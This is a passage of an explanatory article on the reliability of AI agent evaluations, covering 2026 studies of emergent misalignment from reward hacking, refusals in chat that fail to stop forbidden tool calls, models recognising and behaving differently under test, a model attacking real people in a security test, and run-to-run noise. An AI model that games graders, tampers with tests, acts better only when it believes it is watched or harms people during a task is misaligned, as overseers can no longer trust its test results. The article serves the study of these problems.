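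MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied standard safety training, using chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, so a developer who tested only in chat would have missed the remaining misalignment. This resembles CoinRun, because a model that behaves well only in chat earns the same reward in chat training as one that behaves well everywhere.

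Three measures were each effective against the misalignment: safety training on a wider variety of tasks, preventing the cheating, and telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The researchers call the last one inoculation prompting.

Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so outsiders can't rerun the study exactly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the first part with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their control had the same training with the tricks disabled. When they described the tricks in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. When the models knew the tricks only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

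The table shows misalignment rates in per cent for the Olmo runs trained on documents. The published averages cover six tests, and one of them, Frame Colleague, accounts for much of the total.

| Run | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 | 65 | 2.4 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 | 39 | 4.2 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 | 25 | 2.5 |
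| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 | 15 | 3.8 |

Without Frame Colleague, the 7B model's first run ranks best of the four instead of worst. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control, but the 7B model's control had also drifted towards misalignment, so the effect of cheating on that model is less certain. In a setting that combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating was consistent but the wider misalignment was not. Their pipeline ends with the programming tasks, so they don't test the contrast between chat and agentic tasks after safety training.

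In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026), a model can solve a mathematics problem or tamper with the test, and the researchers record correct solutions and passed tests separately. Models learned to cheat when only 1% of their training examples contained cheating. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores, strengthened the habit and spread it beyond the original domain.

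*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a variant of inoculation by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct, instead of putting that message in the prompt. The researchers ran each condition four or five times and included a control with the loopholes closed. The documents didn't prevent the wider misalignment, so the success of inoculation prompting doesn't extend to every way of conveying the same idea.

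### Refusals in chat and refusals through tools

Whether a refusal carries over is easier to test, because researchers can put the same request to a model with and without tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They used a program to detect forbidden tool calls and a separate check to detect refusals in the final message. All six models sometimes refused in words after making the forbidden call. Even when the prompt told models to verify that each request was authorised, 219 such cases remained. A tester who read only the final messages would have counted them as safe.

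Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to tool use. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matched chat and tool-use versions, and defined 20 forbidden actions. The last column of the table is derived from their published overall rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
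|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat is some evidence of safer action. It is associated with half as many unsafe calls for Llama, but only about a sixth fewer for Qwen. Command-R's low rate of unsafe calls is weaker evidence of caution than it appears, because the model often called no tool at all. It called a tool on just 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, but it also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests.

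The tool versions in these pairs not only provide tools but also name the ones to use. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, therefore moved from chat to tool use in steps, keeping the harmful request unchanged. The table gives the average refusal rate (%) across eight open models, and the rates for the models with the largest and smallest overall drops.

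| Condition | Average | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92.2 | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Prompt for an agent, but no tools | 94.3 | 96.3 | 94.0 |
| Tools visible, instruction to answer in text | 76.5 | 55.1 | 87.1 |
| The same, but the prompt also demands a tool call | 68.9 | 39.5 | 85.0 |
| Instruction to carry out the request with tools | 53.0 | 9.6 | 78.0 |

Telling a model that it is an agent made little difference. Showing it the tools accounted for about 16 of the 39 points by which the average fell, and instructing it to use them accounted for the rest. The grading method also changes when tools are added, from a language-model judge to a program that looks for particular tool calls. But the program would miss harmful answers given in text, so the change in grading is more likely to understate the drop than to create it.

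Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful. The models apparently detected the harm but needed a stronger signal of it to refuse. So a chat test of the phone company's support agent can't replace a test with the customer database connected.

Those studies examine models as their developers released them. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) comes closer to the full protocol, because it trained models to refuse in plain text and then counted their tool calls on different harmful requests. Three models made fewer harmful calls and continued to make harmless ones. After the same training, Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmless calls, two other models stopped making them altogether, and another produced garbled output. These results are evidence that refusals can carry over, but one run per model is too few to show how often they do.

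Training directly on agentic tasks has a stronger effect, though the measured effect depends on when in a session researchers test. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), such training raised Qwen3-4B's safety rate at the start of a session from 44.1% to 91.4% on one benchmark. Later in the session, the untrained model had improved to 72.5% and the trained one had fallen to 86.2%, which reduced the advantage from 47 points to 14. The training also made the model less useful.

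Trained conduct can also fade when a model later learns something else. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by training models on agentic tasks, first for safety and then for helpfulness. The researchers expected safety to decline sharply, but 84% of the safety gain remained. Their tasks involved legitimate requests that carry risks, so the figure may not apply to refusals of harmful requests.

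### When a model recognises the test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If it can recognise a test, the move from testing to deployment is itself a shift, even when the tasks are identical. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of episodes that it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. If $q$ is the share that it takes for tests, its overall rate of misconduct is

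$$m = 0.01\,q + 0.10\,(1-q)$$

With $q=0.96$, the rate is about 1.4%. In deployment, with $q=0.05$, it would be about 9.6%, although the model hasn't changed.

In a UK AISI test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of episodes whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure isn't the $q$ of the formula, because a model can consider the possibility and reject it, or behave the same either way.

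The figure is lower on a narrower measure. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

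A model's written output also may not reliably show whether it has detected a test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have detected fewer tests, or it may have written about them less often.

Training can make a model more aware that it is being tested, which complicates comparisons of its conduct before and after training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that some alignment training at least doubled this awareness in OpenAI's o3. In a separate training run, it rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. If misconduct falls after safety training, the model may have learned better conduct or become better at spotting tests. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree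 on this point about models newer than Claude Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). To settle it, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only the signs that it is a test.

Bad conduct in a test still counts as evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real, because that reasoning can be wrong or an excuse. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

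### Tests built from real conversations

Building tests from real usage can make them harder for models to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing identifying details and the old model's last answer, and having the new model write a replacement. Graders then count undesirable behaviour in the new answers. These counts serve as predictions, which the company can compare with the model's behaviour after release.

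OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance. Across several releases, predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. When asked to sort conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of conventional tests.

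Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, using another language model to imitate the tools. At first, a model that compared simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model imitating the tools had access to the project's files and records of earlier tool calls.

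The method has several limits:

- It misses rare behaviour. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.
- It tests one response at a time, following a history that the old model helped to write. A new agent might have got itself into a different situation by then.
- Some of the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss misconduct that the model doesn't write about.
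- Outsiders lack the data. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private data. OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and that usage has changed since then.

Old conversations also reflect the old mix of requests. If the phone company measured conduct separately for each request type, it could approximate the summer mix by replaying its spring conversations and giving more weight to those about mobile data. But this wouldn't show how the agent would treat the company's first broadband customers, because none of the spring conversations involve broadband customers.

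## How much identical runs of the same agent differ

Every comparison of an agent's scores before and after a change assumes that the scores would have been nearly equal without the change. Researchers can check this by running the same agent on the same tasks several times. The simplest case is an agent that learns nothing between tasks, because an agent that learns can also end up with different memories in each run.

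### Ten runs per setting

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks graded by unit tests. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for programming; and the larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two harnesses, a minimal one called nano-agent that the researchers wrote and a richer one called R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained by its developers.

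They also varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one. Ten runs for each of the 12 settings make 60,000 attempts, with about 31 tool calls per attempt. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between runs.

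| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Researchers who ran each agent once, as most do, could have reported any score in a range 2.2 to 6.0 points wide, depending on the setting. The standard deviation measures this noise better than the range does, because the range tends to grow with every extra run.

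Temperature 0 did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation rose in four of the six comparisons and stayed the same in two. But with only ten runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so these data don't show that temperature 0 makes an agent less stable. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

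The choice of harness affected results far more than chance did. At its usual temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the nano-agent harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

Smaller benchmarks are noisier. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 identical runs on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A language model grades this benchmark, so the spread also includes noise from the grading. Ma and colleagues measured that noise separately for their own benchmark.

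### Where the differences come from

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the causes by where in the system they arise. The most obvious is sampling. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program draws one using pseudo-random numbers. Fixing the seed that determines these numbers makes the draw repeatable, but only if the model's input and calculations are also identical.

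On a shared server, the calculations often aren't the same. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. If we round to three significant digits and add 4 to 1,000 twice, we get 1,000 both times. If we add the fours first and then add 8 to 1,000, we get 1,010. A language model adds up very large sets of numbers for each token.

Servers process requests from several users together in a batch. According to *Detent* (2026), the serving software chooses its calculation routines partly by the size of the batch, and different routines can round the same sum differently. The reply to one user can therefore depend on how many others are using the server. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, as concluding that changing load is the main reason model services give different answers to the same input.

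In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on their own graphics card and sent the same request 20 times in each of 12 setups at temperature 0. When the server handled one request at a time, all 20 answers were identical in every setup. When it was also handling other traffic, the answers differed in 4 of the 12 setups.

Hardware and number formats also affect how much identical runs differ. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), using 32-bit numbers largely removes the differences at temperature 0, but using 16-bit formats doesn't. Spreading a model over more processors seemed to make its output less repeatable, while larger batches made it more repeatable.

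Two common serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, offer modes in which the batch has no effect on the result. In the tests for *Detent*, SGLang's mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as normal serving, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. *Detent* keeps the fast routines and fixes only how the software chooses between them, which adds much less time. A company that rents access to a model usually cannot control how the model is served.

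Tools and timing add differences between runs that no model setting can remove. A database entry may change between two runs, or a slow reply may push an agent past its time limit. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same model and harness on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and changed only the computing resources available for each task. The agent scored 6 points higher with no upper limit on resources than with strict limits.

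Fewer crashes explain only a small part of the gain. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict limits to 2.1% at three times the specified resources, but the score hardly changed because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points as the agent could use memory-intensive approaches. In one statistics task, some models first install a large set of standard packages. Under tight limits, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that programs the mathematics itself can still succeed.

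A fixed memory limit distorts a comparison if the spring test runs on one machine and the summer test on another. More runs won't remove that error, because it isn't random. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's response time depends on traffic, though it has not measured the effect. It recommends running tests at several times of day and on several days.

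### How a few tokens become a different solution

A model generates each token based on all the text before it, so one different token changes the probabilities of everything that follows. In an agent, it can also change a tool call, which returns a different result that becomes part of the model's input at every later step. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent given the same customer message may ask a question in one run, check the account in another and pass the case to a human in a third.

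Such differences are more likely to arise in long tasks. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a run of 30,000 tokens would have about a 5% chance of being identical to the previous one.

The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, lowering the temperature from its usual value to 0 only delayed the divergence, from a median of token 5 to token 56.

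In one of their cases, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the code that divides long lists into pages in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, the first began a plan to search for the relevant class, and the second began a plan to check Django's source code. The first run then searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and made a correct repair.

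Two runs can also get the same score after doing quite different things, so a stable score is not enough to conclude that an agent behaves consistently. Bellibatlu and colleagues had small models work through tasks in a simulated medical records system, five times each. With Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, the agent placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, some runs placed no order at all. Yet in 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs got the same pass-or-fail result, almost always a fail. These were weak models, and the study found no task on which an agent succeeded every time while ordering something medically different.

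### Which tasks change

Runs of the same agent usually diverge early, but most tasks still end the same way each time. The agent nearly always solves easy tasks and nearly always fails those far beyond its ability, so the variation in its score comes from the tasks in between.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks such as pricing a financial option. The model solved 24 tasks at least once and 12 of them in all five runs. The median standard deviation of a task's score was 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 0.350 among the tasks whose results moved between pass, partial credit and fail.

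Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tested the model GLM-5.1 on 16 programming scenarios, each with a relaxed and an irritable simulated user, and ran each of the 32 combinations five times. Fifteen combinations passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 had mixed results. Half the combinations were therefore unstable, although the paper calls them a small set. The researchers chose GLM-5.1 because they expected a mid-range model to expose the variation.

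Their overall quality index hides most of this noise because it averages the pass rate with five scores from language-model judges. The index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points, whereas we would expect the pass rate alone to vary by about 6 points from run to run, based on the results for the 32 points.

The table compares these results with three others. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests whether models can operate particle physics software. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models programming puzzles to solve in a single reply, without tools. The figures for SWE-bench Verified are pass@5 minus pass^5.

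| Study | Tasks | Agent or model | Tasks with mixed results over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | 28, particle physics | Ten models | 17.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 99, programming puzzles | 16 models | 20.3% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | 50, Agents' Last Exam | Five agents | 18.0% to 46.0% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | 66, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Five agents | 27.3% to 42.4% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500, SWE-bench Verified | Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 27.1% |
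| Bjarnason and colleagues | 500, SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE in R2E-Gym | 37.4% |
| Podivilov and colleagues | 32, programming | GLM-5.1 | 50.0% |

Unstable tasks, which an agent passes in some runs and fails in others, are usually a minority, but sometimes a large one. Better agents don't necessarily have fewer of them. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on the first run, but failed 21 of those in at least one of the five runs. In Hsu and Lu's telecom test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had mixed results over three attempts on 16 of 66 tasks, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro had mixed results on 33, because Flash could not solve most of the tasks at all. A shift towards requests near the limit of an agent's ability can therefore make its scores noisier as well as lower.

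The share of unstable tasks is uncertain. Sediqin and colleagues measured it twice for Sonnet 4.6 with the same configuration. In one measurement, 22 of 87 tasks had mixed results (25.3%). In a separate set of repeats on 50 of those tasks, 23 did (46.0%), although a random selection should have contained about 13. Adjusting for the different proportions of passes, partial scores and failures in the two sets still gives an expected number of about 13.

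Chance could explain the gap of about ten tasks between the two measurements, but a gap that large would be unusual. Even if each of the 50 tasks had a 50% chance of giving mixed results, the difference between two such measurements would have a standard deviation of only five tasks. Some unrecorded condition, such as server load, may have changed between the two. Five runs per task are also too few to label individual tasks reliably as stable or unstable.

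### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the standard deviation a score would have across many repeats of the whole measurement. To derive it, suppose an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and researchers make $R$ attempts at each of $N$ tasks. The average of the $R$ results on task $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)/R$. Let $\mu_w$, the within-task variance, be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all tasks. It equals half the probability that two attempts at the same task end differently.

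The score is an average over $N$ tasks. If the attempts are independent, the standard error for exactly these tasks is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{fixed}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{NR}}$$

A phone company cares less about these particular tasks than about other requests of the same kind. Another sample of requests might happen to be easier or harder, so we also need $\sigma_b^2$, the variance of the probabilities $p_i$ between tasks:

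$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{new}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)}$$

More attempts per task reduce only the second term in the brackets. Only more tasks can reduce the error that comes from $\sigma_b^2$.

From the breakdown of successes on Hsu and Lu's 66 tasks with the original telecom instruction, the estimated variance is 0.081 within tasks and 0.082 between them, after correcting for the small number of attempts. The table shows the standard error of the agent's pass@1 for new tasks of the same kind under several designs.

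| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1 | 66 | 5.0 |
| 66 | 3 | 198 | 4.1 |
| 66 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.5 |
| 198 | 1 | 198 | 2.9 |

Trying 198 tasks once each gives a more precise estimate of an agent's performance on tasks in general than trying 66 tasks any number of times. For performance on those 66 tasks alone, three attempts at each give a standard error of only 2.0 points, so researchers have to say which of the two their error bars describe.

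Repeats help even less when most of the variance lies between tasks. For Sonnet 4.6 on Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. Even unlimited repeats of each task would make the standard error only 12% smaller than a single run would. On the programming puzzles, Zhou and colleagues estimated that repeats could reduce the standard error by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the least stable one.

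They also point out the common mistake of treating five attempts at each of 99 tasks as 495 independent results. The resulting confidence interval is about half as wide as it should be for performance on new tasks, and about twice as wide as it should be for performance on these 99 tasks.

The best number of attempts depends on what a new task costs. If a task costs $c_t$ to create and an attempt costs $c_a$, the most precise design for a given budget has

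$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_a}}$$

Given the telecom variances, three attempts per task give the most precise pass@1 for a fixed budget if creating a task costs about nine times as much as one attempt. A program assembles the telecom tasks, so new ones probably cost less than that, and more tasks with fewer attempts each would be more precise. But estimating pass^3 requires at least three attempts at each task.

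These formulas fail if something affects many tasks in the same run. On LiveMCPBench, the standard deviation between runs was 5.4 points, but with an average score of 69.4% on 95 tasks, independent attempts can produce at most 4.7. With 23 runs, the excess could be due to chance, or it could come from a slow server or anything else that made a whole run better or worse.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

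To compare two agents, researchers should give both the same tasks and calculate the difference in their scores on each one. A hard task lowers both agents' scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the effect of its difficulty. If $d_i$ is the difference between the agents' average results on task $i$, the standard error of the overall difference across $N$ tasks is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt N$.

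Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much averaging helps for two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Averaging here means repeating each problem until the noise within tasks is negligible.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
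| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Repeated runs often add little precision to a single agent's score on new tasks, because differences in task difficulty are the larger source of error and repeats don't affect them. Repeats help more when two agents are compared on the same tasks. Pairing the results by task removes most of the differences in difficulty, leaving mainly the variation between runs of the same task, which repeats do reduce. Wang found this pattern in most of the tests examined, though it depends on how similar the two models are and on the temperature.

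One of Wang's examples uses SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model in training. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold for significance. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

Pairing results by task works for comparing two agents, or one agent before and after a change to its instruction, as long as the test stays the same. It doesn't work for comparing a frozen agent's scores on spring and summer requests, because the tasks are different. The phone company could still compare two agents within each season by pairing their results on the same tasks.

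### How many runs a three-point difference needs

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues use the usual conventions, a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With a standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and a true difference $\Delta$, each agent needs

$$n\ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

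runs. They don't list a difference of 3 points, but their formula and their lowest, median and highest standard deviations give these answers:

| Standard deviation between runs | Result of the formula | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 3.9 | 4 |
| 1.8 points | 5.7 | 6 |

At the median, one run of each agent would detect the difference only 29% of the time, and the worse agent would score higher about 8% of the time. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

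The formula assumes that researchers already know the standard deviation. If they have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need six runs at the median instead of four. The single run in the first row is enough only if earlier experiments have shown that the agent is that stable.

Detecting a difference between agents also takes more runs when there are fewer tasks. On Hsu and Lu's 66 tasks, the scores of single runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the original instruction have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference (two tasks) between two agents that vary this much would take 22 runs of each.

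All these numbers apply to a fixed set of tasks, because the standard deviations come from repeated runs on the same tasks. A claim about new tasks needs more evidence, since one agent may be better at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose the gap between two agents' true success rates has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. With 500 tasks and the median noise, four runs per agent would detect an average difference of 3 points only 58% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take 13 runs per agent. If the standard deviation were 25 points, no number of runs on 500 tasks would reach 80%, and researchers would need at least 546 tasks.

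## Repeating an experiment on an agent that learns as it goes

When a frozen agent solves a task by luck, only that result is affected, but an agent that learns may save the lucky method to its memory and use it for the rest of the stream. Two runs that start with the same agent and the same tasks can therefore end with agents that have learned different rules. Suppose the phone company's agent asks a customer to restart the phone just as the network recovers, and picture messages start working. If the agent records restarting as the repair, it will waste many later customers' time. In another run, the network recovers a minute later, so the restart achieves nothing and the agent goes on to find a better rule.

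### Why more attempts can't replace more runs

The five flat-text runs in the telecom study by Hsu and Lu began to diverge at the first update, although the model that rewrote the instruction ran at temperature 0. All five began with an instruction of 23,363 characters. After one batch, the lengths ranged from 27,628 to 32,915 characters. After ten batches, they ranged from 65,535 to 100,125.

All attempts in a run's final test use the same instruction, so its good rules and mistakes affect all of them. The flat-text method was tested on 990 final attempts, 198 in each of five runs, and 33% succeeded. If the results were independent, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points. But the five runs' success rates ranged from 18% to 55%, and the standard error calculated from those five rates is 6.2 points, about four times as large. Another thousand attempts with the same five instructions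 would measure their success rates more precisely, but wouldn't show how well the instruction from a sixth run would perform.

With R learning runs and m tests of each final checkpoint, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S)=\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_L^2+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation between learning runs and $\sigma_T$ is the noise from testing one checkpoint. Extra tests reduce only the second term, while extra runs reduce both.

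### Two memory methods, three runs each

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, measured how much learning runs differ on web-browsing tasks. The researchers, who work at the software company Salesforce, tested two memory methods:

- Agent Workflow Memory saves short step-by-step procedures from successful attempts and shows all of them to the agent in every later task.
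- ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from successes and failures, and retrieves only those that seem relevant.

The experiment used the 812 tasks of WebArena, 910 from VisualWebArena, which also requires the agent to understand pictures, and 267 from SCUBA, a benchmark of customer-management software. GPT-5-mini operated the browser and wrote the memories. Each agent went through each benchmark three times, starting with an empty memory. When writing memories, GPT-5-mini was told whether each attempt had really passed, so errors by a judge model could not add to the differences between runs.

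The three benchmarks have 12 domains, such as shopping and maps, which gives 24 comparisons between a memory method and the agent without memory. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. In WebArena's GitLab domain, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

Three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation, and the agent without memory seems to have been unusually stable by chance. On SCUBA's 158 administrator tasks, its standard deviation was only 0.30 points, so Agent Workflow Memory's 2.09 points counted as a sevenfold increase. But the agent without memory had results that differed between runs on 25% of those tasks, which should produce a standard deviation of about 1.9 points if attempts are independent. When the same calculation is applied to every domain,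 the memory agents exceed the expected noise in 12 of the 24 cases, compared with about nine by chance alone.

Further tests by Ye and colleagues gave mixed results. With six runs on WebArena instead of three, ReasoningBank's results still varied more than those of the agent without memory in five of six domains. With two other models and two task orders, they varied more in 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B but only 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory can make runs diverge, but these data don't show that it usually does.

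Whatever the answer to that question, there is a case against relying on one run. ReasoningBank raised the average score on WebArena by 1.5 points, from 54.8% to 56.3%. Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, gave p = 0.23, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 23% of the time if memory had no effect. With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07.

### A shortcut that spread

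In one WebArena task, the agent must say whether a driver can get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. In one run, the map website failed to show a route. The agent read the coordinates of both places from the page's URL and applied the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. It got 21.7 km, multiplied this by about 1.3 to allow for the roads, assumed a few plausible speeds and answered yes. The agent passed because the automatic check only looks for the word "yes".

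ReasoningBank then stored the advice to estimate routes from coordinates when the map doesn't load. The agent retrieved this advice in later map tasks, including some where an estimate wasn't good enough. Ye and colleagues found that the formula entered the memory at different times in different runs, and the agent used it more often when it entered earlier. This may help explain why the standard deviation on map tasks rose from 1.3 points without memory to 3.9 with ReasoningBank.

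An agent can also learn false lessons from grading errors. One agent correctly answered that a customer had spent \$0.00 on a certain day, but the check accepted only "0" and marked the answer wrong. The agent concluded that it should look for purchases under other accounts.

Bad lessons are also common in other systems. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, froze the memories of four systems partway through streams from *Continual Learning Bench* and split them into single claims. They removed one claim at a time and ran the later tasks with and without it, five times each. They called a claim harmful if the 95% confidence interval for its effect was entirely below zero. Between 12% and 33% of claims were harmful, depending on the system and the tasks. If no claim had any effect, this test would label only about 2.5% of them harmful.

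Waiting for more evidence reduces the damage. In Huang and Ma's proposed system, the agent may immediately use a claim that feedback from the environment has already confirmed. A more general claim has to wait until the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it by three. On the database task, this system averaged 0.281 over five runs, compared with 0.225 when it used every claim at once and 0.265 when it made every claim wait.

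### When the order of the tasks changes

An agent's words and actions vary by chance from one learning run to the next, but the order of the tasks also affects what it learns. Researchers usually present benchmark tasks in order of their identification numbers. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, this order ran from easy to hard. The success rate of the agent without memory started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about the 150th task.

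They therefore repeated the WebArena and VisualWebArena experiments with the tasks in two random orders, running each order three times. The table gives average success rates as percentages. An agent without memory starts each task afresh, so its score is the reference for every order.

| Tasks and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
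| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
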